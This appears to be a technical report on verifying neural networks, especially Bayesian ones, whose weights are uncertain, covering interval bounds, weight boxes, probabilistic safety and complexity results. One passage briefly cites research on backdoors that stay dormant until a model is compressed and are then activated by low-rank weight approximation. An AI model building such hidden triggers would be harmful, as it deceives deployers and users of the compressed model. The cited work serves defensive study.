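# Certifying Bayesian neural networks against uncertainty in their weights

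## Networks with uncertain weights and what a certificate says about them

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of numbers called weights. Training chooses the weights, and most software then treats them as fixed. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over the weights. Each draw from this distribution gives an ordinary network with fixed weights, called a deterministic network. Certifying a network means proving that its output stays within stated limits for a set of cases, usually infinitely many. For a deterministic network, the cases are normally different inputs. For a BNN, they also include different weights, and the proof often gives a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the distribution stays within the limits.

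The demand for proof arose because tests can miss adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence. The usual test searches for them by following the gradient of the network's error. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after such a search with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a two.

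### The certificate for a changed input

Each neuron in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Most verification work assumes the activation ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Here w denotes all the weights and biases together, and f_w(x) denotes the network's output on input x.

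An input-robustness certificate needs two sets. The input region T is usually a small box: every coordinate may move by up to ε from a given test input. The safe set S contains the acceptable outputs, described by linear inequalities, such as "the score of the true class is at least as high as every other score". With the weights fixed, the certificate is a proof that

for all x in T, f_w(x) lies in S.

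A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show how such a proof works:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

The neurons output 1.5 and 0.5 at the test input (1, 0.5), so y = 1. Let S be the set of outputs with y ≥ 0.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, layer by layer, an interval that contains every value each neuron can take. For a weighted sum, IBP can conveniently track the midpoint and radius of each interval. The midpoints go through the layer like an ordinary input, and the radii go through with every weight replaced by its absolute value and no bias. ReLU never decreases, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. With ε = 0.1, the first sum has midpoint 1.5 and radius 0.2, giving [1.3, 1.7], and the second lies in [0.3, 0.7]. ReLU changes neither interval. The output is then at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4, which proves that the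 network maps every point of T into S.

Now let ε = 0.3. The sums lie in [0.9, 2.1] and [−0.1, 1.1], ReLU cuts the second to [0, 1.1], and the output interval becomes [−0.2, 2.1]. IBP can no longer certify the property, even though it still holds, since the lowest output the network can produce on this region is 0.4. The bound is too pessimistic because IBP ignores that both neurons receive the same x₁, and so combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.7, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 1.3.

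For this network, the IBP lower bound is 1 − 4ε in the range where it is useful, so IBP certifies the property up to ε = 0.25. The property actually holds up to ε = 0.5 and fails beyond that. For example, at ε = 0.6 the region contains (1, −0.1), where y = −0.2.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. IBP is sound because its intervals always contain the real values. It is not complete, because for every ε between 0.25 and 0.5 the property is true but IBP fails to certify it. Linear bound propagation (LBP) carries linear functions instead of intervals, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons but takes more time.

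A complete method would settle the case ε = 0.3 by splitting on the second neuron, the only one whose sum can have either sign. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If x₁ < x₂, the neuron outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is more than 1.4. Both cases are safe, so the property holds. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) represents the same kind of split with one binary variable per undecided neuron. The number of cases can double with every such neuron, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

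This is why loose bounds are still used. Gowal and colleagues estimated that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, which is little enough to use it during training. They found that training a network against the bound makes the bound fairly tight. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, they reduced the verified error rate, which counts both wrong and uncertified answers, from 19.32% to 8.05%.

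Input verification now has standard file formats and a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or producing a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. This scoring penalizes unsoundness far more than incompleteness, which seems about right for safety proofs.

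### Putting a distribution over the weights

Bayesian training starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weights chosen before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the training data D if the weights were w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w),

and the BNN predicts by averaging the outputs of its networks over this posterior. Where the data leave the weights undetermined, the posterior is wide and the networks drawn from it disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this epistemic uncertainty: ignorance about the parameters, which more data could in principle remove.

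Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size. Gaussian variational inference replaces it with a distribution q(w) that is easy to handle, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) fit these numbers by ordinary gradient descent on

KL[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)].

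The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from the prior, and the second rewards weights that fit the data. The trained network stores two numbers per weight, compared with one in a deterministic network.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) runs a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior, and keeps a finite list of the weight vectors it visits. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons during both training and prediction. Each pattern of switched-off neurons gives a different network, which the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) likens to a sample from the posterior.

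How useful a certificate is depends on how the posterior is approximated. HMC on the full dataset serves as the reference posterior, and according to Gillis and Trappenberg, comparisons with it confirm that approximations requiring less computation often differ from it substantially. A certified probability of 0.99 under an approximate posterior q applies only to q, and no verifier checks whether q resembles the true posterior.

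### From a distribution to a weight box

A Gaussian gives some density to every real number, however large. A BNN with Gaussian weights therefore includes, with tiny probability, networks with absurd weights and absurd outputs, and a proof that all of its networks are safe is normally out of the question. Certification works on a bounded piece of weight space instead. The usual piece is a weight box, in which each weight ranges over its own interval. (Papers also call it a hyper-rectangle or an orthotope.)

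One way to get a box is to cut every Gaussian k standard deviations either side of its mean, so that weight j ranges over [μ_j − kσ_j, μ_j + kσ_j]. The other is to draw a weight vector from the posterior and build the box around it. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) makes the box's width in each weight proportional to that weight's standard deviation. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) uses the same margin γ on either side of every drawn weight. Draws tend to land where the posterior is dense, which is where a box is most useful.

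The box shape makes the probability easy to compute. If the weights are independent Gaussians and weight j ranges over [l_j, u_j], the posterior mass of the box B is

P(B) = ∏_j [ Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j) ],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A single weight cut at one standard deviation keeps 68.3% of its mass, at two 95.4%, at three 99.7%, and the factors multiply across weights.

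Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues point out in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* that the integral has to be estimated by sampling when the posterior comes from HMC or dropout. The 2023 paper handles HMC more neatly. It treats the finite list of samples as the distribution and sets γ to zero, so each box shrinks to a single stored network with a known probability. The certificate then covers only the stored networks.

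Batten and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. The network is y = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)), and each of its two weights has a standard normal distribution. The input is fixed at x = 1, and an output is safe if y ≤ 1. If either weight is negative, the output is zero, so the network is unsafe exactly when both weights are positive and w₁w₂ > 1. Integrating over the safe weights gives a probability of about 0.948 that a drawn network is safe.

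Cutting both Gaussians at one standard deviation gives a box in which neither weight exceeds 1, so their product doesn't either, and every network in the box is safe. Such a box is called a safe weight set. Its mass is 0.683², or about 0.466, which is a certified lower bound on the true probability of 0.948 that the network is safe. Cutting at two standard deviations would capture 0.911 of the mass, but the corner where both weights equal 2 gives y = 4, and a single unsafe point disqualifies the whole box. It is better to add a second box that does not overlap the first, such as w₁ between −3 and −1 with w₂ between −3 and 3. This box is safe because w₁ is negative throughout, and it raises the certified total to about 0.623. The true safe set here is a curved region of infinite extent, and the certified bound is the probability mass of the part that the boxes cover.

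### Other reasons why weights are uncertain

In practice, a BNN draws several new sets of weights each time someone uses it and runs one forward pass with each set. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) aims to reduce the time this takes by running the passes in parallel. The output therefore depends on particular networks that nobody has tested, which is reason enough to want a guarantee that covers a range of possible weights. Deterministic networks need such a guarantee too, because the weights in the hardware often differ from the trained weights.

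Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses one fault model for attackers who flip bits in memory, radiation that flips them, and analog chips. In each case, a proof has to cover the parameters as well as the inputs, and Wurm shows that this makes verification harder in a precise sense.

Analog in-memory chips do the multiplication inside the memory that holds the weights, and they distort those weights. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (Fang and Wang, 2026) gives formulas for the main distortions. Read noise adds a random error with mean zero, programming variability and drift multiply each weight by a factor, and a stuck cell replaces its weight with a constant. Fang and Wang simulated a chip with a mixture of such faults, including some outside the weights, running a standard image classifier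 (ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 photographs). Accuracy was 35.77% when nothing compensated for the faults. For read noise, variability and drift, training with simulated distortions restored accuracy to near the ideal level. This result is about average accuracy and proves nothing about any particular input.

Quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of levels, is milder. With 256 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.0078 apart, so rounding moves no weight in that range by more than about 0.004.

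A box suits some of these causes better than others. It works well for rounding and drift, which keep each weight near its intended value. For example, a drift factor between 0.9 and 1 turns a positive weight W into the interval [0.9W, W]. A flipped bit can move a weight much further. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which no box of useful width contains. A stuck cell falls between these cases, because the interval must extend to the value at which the cell might stick.

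A box that covers all rounding of the stored weights may still miss part of the numerical error. Szász and colleagues note that the trained weights may not be exactly representable in the deployed system, but their main concern is the order of operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 when computed from left to right with downward rounding, and 1 when the two large numbers cancel first. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' deployed outputs.

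### The three questions

Work on uncertain weights keeps returning to three questions. In the notation above, with B a weight box, they are:

1. **Is every network in the box safe?** For all w in B and all x in T, does f_w(x) lie in S?
2. **How probable is a safe network?** What is P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w ~ p(w | D) that f_w(x) lies in S for all x in T? This is probabilistic robustness, also called probabilistic safety.
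3. **Is the averaged prediction safe?** For all x in T, does ŷ(x) lie in S, where ŷ(x) is the decision the BNN takes after averaging over the posterior? This is decision robustness. In regression ŷ(x) is the mean output E_w[f_w(x)]. In classification it is the class with the highest mean probability, and S specifies which classes are acceptable.

The first question concerns the worst case. It requires no distribution over the weights, so it applies to a quantised network or a chip whose weights drift as well as to a BNN. The answer to the second is a probability, which a user may require to reach a threshold such as 0.99. The third takes the worst case over inputs but the average over weights. All three allow the input to vary along with the weights. If T contains only one point, only the weights are uncertain.

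A yes to the first question partly answers the second, because if every network in B is safe, then P_safe is at least P(B), as in the two-weight example. If the answer is no, we learn very little about P_safe, since a single unsafe network in B is enough to produce that answer.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse, but neither answer implies the other. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally probable networks, and each fails at a single input in T, a different one for each network. At any input, at least nine of the ten are safe. But no network is safe on all of T, so P_safe is zero. (Wicker and colleagues state the general rule that P_safe can never exceed the lowest probability of a safe output at any single input.) The averaged decision may still be right at every input in T, because the nine safe networks can outweigh the one that fails.

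The averaged prediction can also be unsafe when P_safe is high. Let safe mean y ≥ 0, and suppose that 99% of the networks output 1 throughout T while the remaining 1% output −1000. Then P_safe is 0.99, but the averaged prediction is −9.01, which is unsafe at every input in T. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits this effect in classifiers but does not eliminate it. With two classes, if 60% of the networks give the right class a probability of 0.51 and the others give it zero, the average is 0.306 and the BNN picks the wrong class, even though most of its networks pick the right one.

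## How uncertainty in the weights differs from a changed input

The weights of a network can be treated as extra inputs. If we write F(x, w) instead of f_w(x), a weight box becomes an input region with perhaps a million extra coordinates. An existing input verifier can't handle this larger region as it stands, because an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by known constants, whereas an uncertain weight multiplies a value that may itself be uncertain. These multiplications occur in every layer.

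### How far one neuron moves

A neuron in the first layer computes the sum z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If each input coordinate changes by at most ε, the sum changes by at most ε‖w‖₁, where the 1-norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If each weight changes by at most d instead, the sum changes by at most d‖x‖₁, plus another d if the bias also changes by at most d. Apart from the bias term, the two bounds have the same form with weights and inputs swapped.

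However, weight and input changes of the same size can shift the sum by very different amounts. An image of 28 × 28 pixels with an average brightness of 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a 1-norm of about 100, so changing each weight by d = 0.01 can shift the sum by about 1. If the neuron's weights have a 1-norm of 10, an input change must reach about 0.1 per pixel to do the same.

The effect of a weight change also depends on which input the network receives. A weight attached to a black pixel contributes nothing to the sum, so changing it has no effect, while in a bright image changes to nearly all the weights matter. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces a chosen change in the output. For a single input, if the layer receives the vector z and its sums must move by the vector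 v, the smallest weight change has Euclidean size ‖v‖/‖z‖. Doubling the layer's input therefore halves the weight change needed to move the sums by v.

They also give a bound in terms of the classification margin, which is the true class's score minus the next highest score. If no weight changes by more than d, and this moves each score by at most Ld, the predicted class can change only if the margin is at most 2Ld. For a final layer whose inputs have a 1-norm of 100, L is 100. A margin above 2 therefore guarantees that the predicted class stays the same when each of that layer's weights changes by at most 0.01.

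When inputs and weights change together, their product adds a term ηⱼδⱼ to the two separate shifts, where ηⱼ is the weight change and δⱼ the input change. This term comes from expanding (wⱼ + ηⱼ)(xⱼ + δⱼ), and over n inputs it contributes up to ndε. With 784 pixels, d = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it can add up to 0.78 to the two shifts of 1 computed above, so a certificate that omits it would be unsound.

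All these bounds assume the worst case, in which every weight moves in the most harmful direction at once. Random errors mostly cancel. For 100 inputs equal to 1, independent weight errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 produce an error in the sum with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the worst corner of a box with d = 0.01 shifts the sum by 1. A weight box therefore includes combinations of weights that a BNN would almost never draw. A narrower box would reduce the worst-case shift, but in many dimensions it would hold very little probability.

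### New errors in every layer

An input change enters the network once, and the later layers process it with known weights. Uncertain weights add a new error in each layer, and the next layer multiplies that error by its own uncertain weights.

In an example chain of ten neurons, each neuron has one incoming weight of 1 and no bias, and the input is 1. Changing the input by up to 0.1 gives outputs in [0.9, 1.1], while changing every weight by up to 0.1 gives outputs from 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59. To guarantee an output within [0.9, 1.1], the tolerance on each weight would have to be about 0.0096, roughly a tenth of the input tolerance.

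We can follow the growth through one layer. Suppose the incoming value lies within r of a midpoint c, and the weight lies within D of a midpoint W. The product then lies within

|W|r + D|c| + Dr

of Wc. With fixed weights D is zero and only |W|r remains, so a layer with a small weight shrinks the error it receives. The term D|c| is there even when the incoming value is exact. Later layers may still shrink it, but nothing comes after the last layer to shrink that layer's own error.

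The chain also shows why extrapolating from small changes is risky. If the input changes by t, the output is 1 + t, which is a straight line. If all ten weights change by t instead, the output is (1 + t)¹⁰, which the straight line 1 + 10t approximates well only when t is near zero. At t = 0.1, the line gives 2, but the true value is 2.59.

A chain of ones is an extreme case. In a trained network, many neurons may be switched off and contributions may cancel. But a certificate has to account for possible compounding, even if it turns out to have little effect on the particular network.

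### Weights have no natural scale

Pixel brightness has a fixed scale, so an input change of 0.1 per pixel has a definite meaning, but a weight change of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how the network distributes its weights between layers.

If we multiply all the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and divide the weights of the next layer by 10, the network computes exactly the same function, because ReLU(cs) = c·ReLU(s) for every positive c. Its robustness to input changes is therefore identical.

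Weight boxes of the same size can contain different functions even when the networks at their centres compute the same function. For example, y = w₂·ReLU(w₁x) is the same function whether both weights equal 1 or w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. If each weight may move by 0.1, the output at x = 1 lies in [0.81, 1.21] for the first pair of weights. For the second pair, w₂ can range from 0 to 0.2, so the output lies in [0, 2.02]. Multiplying w₁ and dividing w₂ by a large enough factor makes the same tolerance of 0.1 violate any safety margin.

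Input robustness alone therefore does not imply robustness to a fixed weight change. If the two occur together in experiments, that is a property of the networks that training produces.

In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier bounds on the effect of parameter changes don't account for this symmetry. Their bound compares networks using the products of weights along paths from input to output. In the example, the product is 1 both before rescaling (1 × 1) and afterwards (10 × 0.1), so the comparison treats the two versions as the same network.

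A simpler remedy is to state the tolerance relative to the weights. The verification tool *NNV3* (2026) handles weight changes as well as input changes, and its tests use tolerances of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of each layer's weight range. These match the error from rounding to 10, 9, 8 and 7 bits. Multiplying a whole layer by 10 also multiplies its range and tolerance by 10, so the box still contains the same functions.

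Rescaling the network affects the two ways of sizing a box for a BNN differently. If we rescale a Gaussian posterior along with the network, its standard deviations change by the same factors. A box with widths proportional to the standard deviations, like those of Batten and colleagues, therefore contains the same functions and has the same probability as before. If the box instead has the same margin for every weight, both its functions and its probability change.

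The prior favours some scales over others. Under a standard normal prior, the pair (1, 1) has about 2 × 10²¹ times the density of the pair (10, 0.1), even though both define the same function. Bayesian training therefore discourages very lopsided weights, whereas nothing similar discourages them in a deterministic network that someone has rescaled for convenience.

### One draw of weights for every input

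An attacker who changes inputs can choose a different change for each image, but an error in the weights stays the same for every image until someone replaces the weights.

Consider y = wx with w = 1 and two test inputs, 1 and −1. Let an output be acceptable if it is no more than 0.05 below its nominal value. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can lower both inputs and make both outputs fail. Changing the weight by −0.1 makes the output at 1 fail but raises the output at −1, and changing it by +0.1 does the reverse, so no single weight makes both outputs fail.

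A verifier that checks each input separately against all weights in the box certifies neither input here, because for each one, some weights in the box make the network fail. Yet every network in the box gets at least one of the two inputs right. Across a whole test set, the share of inputs certified this way is a valid lower bound on the share that any one network in the box handles safely, but it can be far below that share.

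Evans and Tanner's formula for several inputs writes the restriction as ΔW·Z = V, where ΔW is the change in a layer's weights, the columns of Z are the vectors that arrive at the layer, and the columns of V are the desired shifts of its sums. If the columns of Z are linearly independent, a solution exists for any V, but when there are more inputs than the layer has incoming values, most choices of V have no solution.

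A single change to the weights can still do a lot of damage across inputs if someone has prepared the network for it. Evans and Tanner study backdoors that stay inactive until a user compresses the model. Their experiments show that replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations can reliably activate such a backdoor, while the uncompressed model keeps its accuracy.

The same distinction determines whether P_safe applies to a system's whole lifetime or only to a single prediction. If P_safe is 0.99, a device that draws its weights once and keeps them has at least a 99% chance of never producing an unsafe output on T, however many inputs from T it receives. If a system instead draws new weights for each of 100 predictions, the chance that every draw gives a safe network is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

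### Products of unknowns

The extra term ηⱼδⱼ from the single neuron matters more in exact verification, where Wurm shows that it can change the problem's complexity class.

A decision problem is in P if an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. It is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For a ReLU network with known weights, deciding whether T contains an unsafe input is in NP. The certificate specifies which neurons are active and which safety inequality fails. Checking it then means solving a linear program, a system of linear constraints, which takes polynomial time. The opposite question, whether every input in T is safe, is in co-NP, the class of problems in which every "no" has such a certificate.

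With identity activations, where each neuron passes on its sum unchanged, the network is a single linear map plus a constant. There is no activation pattern to guess, and verification with known weights and linear constraints is in P.

Now let the weights vary. Each neuron contributes an equation of the form

y_v = Σ_u θ_uv y_u + b_v,

in which both the weight θ_uv and the incoming value y_u are unknown. The system is no longer linear. The natural home for such systems is the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The complexity class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to this one in polynomial time. All of NP lies inside it, and complexity theorists generally expect it to be larger than NP. One difficulty is that a solution need not have a finite description in digits, as the equation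 x² = 2 already shows.

Wurm's theorem concerns the attacker's question of whether some weights in the box and some input in T drive the output into a given unsafe region. He proves that this question is complete for ∃ℝ, which means that it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. This holds even for networks with only identity activations. It also holds when every weight's tolerance is at most P⁻ᶜ, where P is the number of weights and c is any constant fixed in advance. With c = 2 and a million weights, no tolerance would exceed 10⁻¹². The theorem also holds for ReLU networks. For these, the certifier's question of whether all weights and inputs are safe is complete for ∀ℝ, the corresponding class for statements about all real numbers.

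The proof starts from a restricted form of the existential theory of the reals that Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth had shown to be complete. Each variable lies in a short interval between ½ and 2, and every constraint has the form ξ_a + ξ_b = ξ_c or ξ_a·ξ_b = 1. Wurm turns such a system into a network as follows.

1. Fix the network's input at 1. For each variable ξ_a, add a neuron v_a whose only incoming weight ranges over that variable's interval. The neuron's value is then the value of the variable.
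2. For each sum, require the outputs to satisfy v_a + v_b = v_c. This is a linear condition and needs no new weight.
3. For each product, add a new weight q and use it on two edges. One edge leads from the input to a neuron o, so o = q. The other leads from v_a to a neuron m, so m = q·v_a. Require o = v_b and m = 1, and together these give v_a·v_b = 1.

Some weights in the box meet all the output conditions if and only if the original system has a solution. All the values are positive, so replacing the identity with ReLU doesn't change this result. For the certifier's question, Wurm computes the absolute value of the error s in each output condition as ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), then adds these up. The total is positive for every weight vector in the box if and only if the system has no solution.

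The constraints ξ_a·ξ_b = 1 and ξ_b + ξ_b = ξ_a make a small example. Their only solution in the permitted range is ξ_a = √2 and ξ_b = 1/√2. The corresponding network has a fault, but only at irrational weights, so an attacker could not prove the fault exists by writing the weights out in digits. (An irrational solution does not by itself make a problem hard. For that we need the whole reduction.)

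A MILP cannot handle the general problem by adding the weights as variables, because the constraints would contain products of variables. Reformulating the problem as a MILP in polynomial time is also impossible unless ∃ℝ is contained in NP, because deciding whether a MILP has a solution is in NP. Wurm recommends methods from polynomial optimisation and methods that split the weight intervals, and accepts that they are incomplete.

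The paper is a preprint dated 25 September 2026. Wurm says that he used a large language model to draft arguments and that he checked every proof himself. The reduction is short, and its steps are valid.

### How far the theorem reaches

The hardness depends on exactness. In the network above, an output is unsafe only if it satisfies a list of equations exactly, so one that misses them by 10⁻³⁰ counts as safe. If a verifier only has to detect violations of at least a stated size τ, over a bounded input region, then the weights and the input can be rounded to enough digits to preserve at least half of the violation. The number of digits needed grows only polynomially with the length of the description of the network and τ, so the rounded values are a short certificate and this version of the attacker's question is back in NP. The question is also in NP if the weights can take only finitely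 many stored values, since an attacker can write them down.

A more important limit is that the proof requires weight sharing, meaning that one stored weight, q, is used on two edges. Wurm says he does not know the complexity when each weight has its own interval and appears on only one edge, and he lists this case first among his open problems. He suspects that such networks express interval constraints rather than products.

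A short argument confirms this suspicion. It is original to this report and nobody has reviewed it, so the full argument follows. Let the weight from node u to neuron v range over [l_uv, r_uv], independently of all other weights, and let a_u be the value that node u passes on.

1. Hold the incoming values a_u fixed. If a_u is positive or zero, the product of weight and value ranges over [l_uv·a_u, r_uv·a_u]. If a_u is negative, the two ends swap. The weights move independently, so the neuron's sum s_v takes every value between a lower end L_v and an upper end U_v, which we get by adding up the lower ends and the upper ends of the products and including the bias.
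2. No two neurons use the same weight. We can therefore choose the weights of each neuron without disturbing any other. A list of inputs, sums and neuron values comes from some network in the box exactly when every sum satisfies L_v ≤ s_v ≤ U_v and every neuron value is the activation of its sum. The weights have disappeared from the problem.
3. Once we know the sign of every a_u, both L_v and U_v are linear in the incoming values. A certificate lists these signs, the active ReLU neurons and the safety inequality that fails. The rest is a linear program.

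So when each uncertain weight appears on only one edge, the attacker's question is in NP and the certifier's question is in co-NP. For ReLU networks, these are the same classes as for ordinary input verification. The hardness also carries over, because a box of zero width fixes the weights and leaves an ordinary network. Wurm's result cannot extend to this case unless ∃ℝ equals NP.

This is the case for a fully connected BNN with a weight box, because each weight links one pair of neurons and the box gives it its own interval.

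The argument is less novel than it may look, because one layer of it is a classical result. Horáček, Hladík and Černý (2016), in *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity*, survey equations whose coefficients are known only up to intervals. The Oettli–Prager theorem, which they use throughout, implies that some matrix with midpoint A and entrywise radius Δ maps x to s exactly when

|s − Ax| ≤ Δ|x|

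holds in every row. This is the condition L_v ≤ s_v ≤ U_v without a bias. Guessing the signs of x and then solving a linear program is also a standard technique in that field.

Their survey also shows that, even in the unshared case, deciding whether an interval system has any solution is NP-complete. Such a system corresponds to a single network layer with identity activations, uncertain weights and unrestricted inputs. With known weights the same question is in P, so uncertain weights make even this layer harder, though not as hard as ∃ℝ. If the solution must be nonnegative, the problem is in P again because there are no signs to guess.

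Nonnegative values are common in practice. Pixel intensities are nonnegative, and so are the outputs of ReLU neurons. If the input region also contains only nonnegative values, every neuron v in a fully connected ReLU network satisfies

b_v + Σ_u l_uv a_u ≤ s_v ≤ b_v + Σ_u r_uv a_u,

with no signs to guess at all. A MILP can use these inequalities directly, with one binary variable per undecided neuron as in input verification. There will usually be more undecided neurons, since uncertain weights widen the range of each sum.

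Batten and colleagues write that complete methods such as MILP cannot be used directly for BNNs, because consecutive layers multiply variables that encode weights. Their two-weight example, y = ReLU(w₂·ReLU(w₁x)) at x = 1, shows that this is right for describing the full set of safe weights, but not for checking whether a given box of weights is safe. The boundary of the safe set is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which no finite list of linear inequalities describes exactly. But for the box with both weights in [−2, 2], the inner neuron's value h lies between 0 and 2, and the outer sum lies between −2h and 2h. These bounds give the exact maximum output, 4, without multiplying w₁ by w₂.

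Their statement holds for an encoding that keeps the weights as variables, and it fairly describes why P_safe is infeasible to compute exactly. It does not rule out using MILP to decide whether one given box is safe in a fully connected network, where the obstacle is running time. Researchers had already published MILP encodings of networks with interval weights, and Batten and colleagues mention one, noting that it works only for small networks.

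### When one weight appears in several places

The argument doesn't apply to convolutional layers. A 3 × 3 filter that slides over a 28 × 28 image one pixel at a time produces 26 × 26 outputs, so each of its nine weights is used in 676 sums. We can't choose a weight's value separately for each sum, so step 2 fails. Recurrent networks have the same problem because they apply the same weights at every time step.

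A verifier can still treat the 676 copies as independent. This is sound, because the enlarged set of networks contains all the real ones, but it is no longer complete. Horáček and colleagues give a standard example. If x lies in [−2, 1], then x² lies in [0, 4], but multiplying the interval by itself as if the factors were independent gives [−2, 4]. A chain of two identity neurons that share one weight in [−2, 1] computes this square from the input 1. A verifier that treats the two copies of the weight as independent cannot prove that the output is never negative.

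The same gap appears in ordinary linear systems. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that when matrix entries depend on common parameters, the direct analogue of the Oettli–Prager condition is necessary but no longer sufficient. The region it describes then contains all the solutions but may also contain other points.

Whether the copies of a filter weight are tied depends on the cause of the uncertainty. A BNN draws one value for each filter weight and uses it at all 676 positions, and a bit flip in a shared weight table also affects every position. But if an analog chip stores a separate copy for each position, the copies can drift independently, and the unshared model is correct.

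Checking several inputs at once has much the same effect as sharing weights. Suppose we want to know whether a single weight vector in the box fails on both of two given images. Each weight is then used in two computations, one per image, and must have the same value in both. The short argument does not cover this question, even for a fully connected network.

### Random noise in the weights

Worst-case hardness often depends on finely tuned instances, so the randomness in a BNN's weights might make verification easier by disrupting that tuning. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this possibility with smoothed analysis. An adversary picks a network, a little random noise is added to it, and the verifier's running time is averaged over the noise.

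Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, clips the results to [−2, 2] and rounds them to a fine grid. He proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP contains the problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and few researchers believe it includes NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

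The proof encodes a logical formula with m clauses as a network with four ReLU neurons per clause. The network's largest output is one third of the greatest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses are false under every assignment. The largest output is 20m/60 in the first case and at most 18m/60 in the second, so a safety threshold of 19m/60 separates them with a margin of at least m/60 on each side.

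The noise moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average, which follows from adding up the effects of all the weight errors, much as in the bound for a single neuron. The margin also grows in proportion to m and stays larger than the noise. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), or about 0.0003 for m = 64 clauses.

Wurm explains that Soltanalian's weight uncertainty differs from his own. Soltanalian's noise is added once, before verification starts, so the verifier knows the weights and has to consider only the inputs. In Wurm's problem, the verifier has to consider all weights in the box, and neither theorem implies the other.

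A common way to estimate P_safe for a BNN is to draw networks from the posterior and verify each one exactly. If the posterior is an independent Gaussian, each draw adds Gaussian noise to the mean weights, which is close to Soltanalian's setting apart from the clipping and rounding. Someone using this procedure therefore cannot count on the random draw to make verification fast. Soltanalian's theorem leaves open that most trained networks are easy to verify, with or without noise.

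## Weight intervals in ordinary networks, 2019 to 2021

The first verifiers for uncertain weights came from work on deterministic networks. Between 2019 and 2021, four groups bounded the output of a network whose weights range over a given set. One group wanted a smaller network to verify, another wanted to round weights safely, and the other two studied why networks generalise to new data. None started from a posterior, but their bounds still apply to weight boxes.

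### Merging neurons

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) describes a method for verifying ordinary networks that are too large for a MILP solver. The method, first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, replaces the network with a smaller one that can produce every output of the original and possibly others. If all outputs of the smaller network are safe, the original is safe too.

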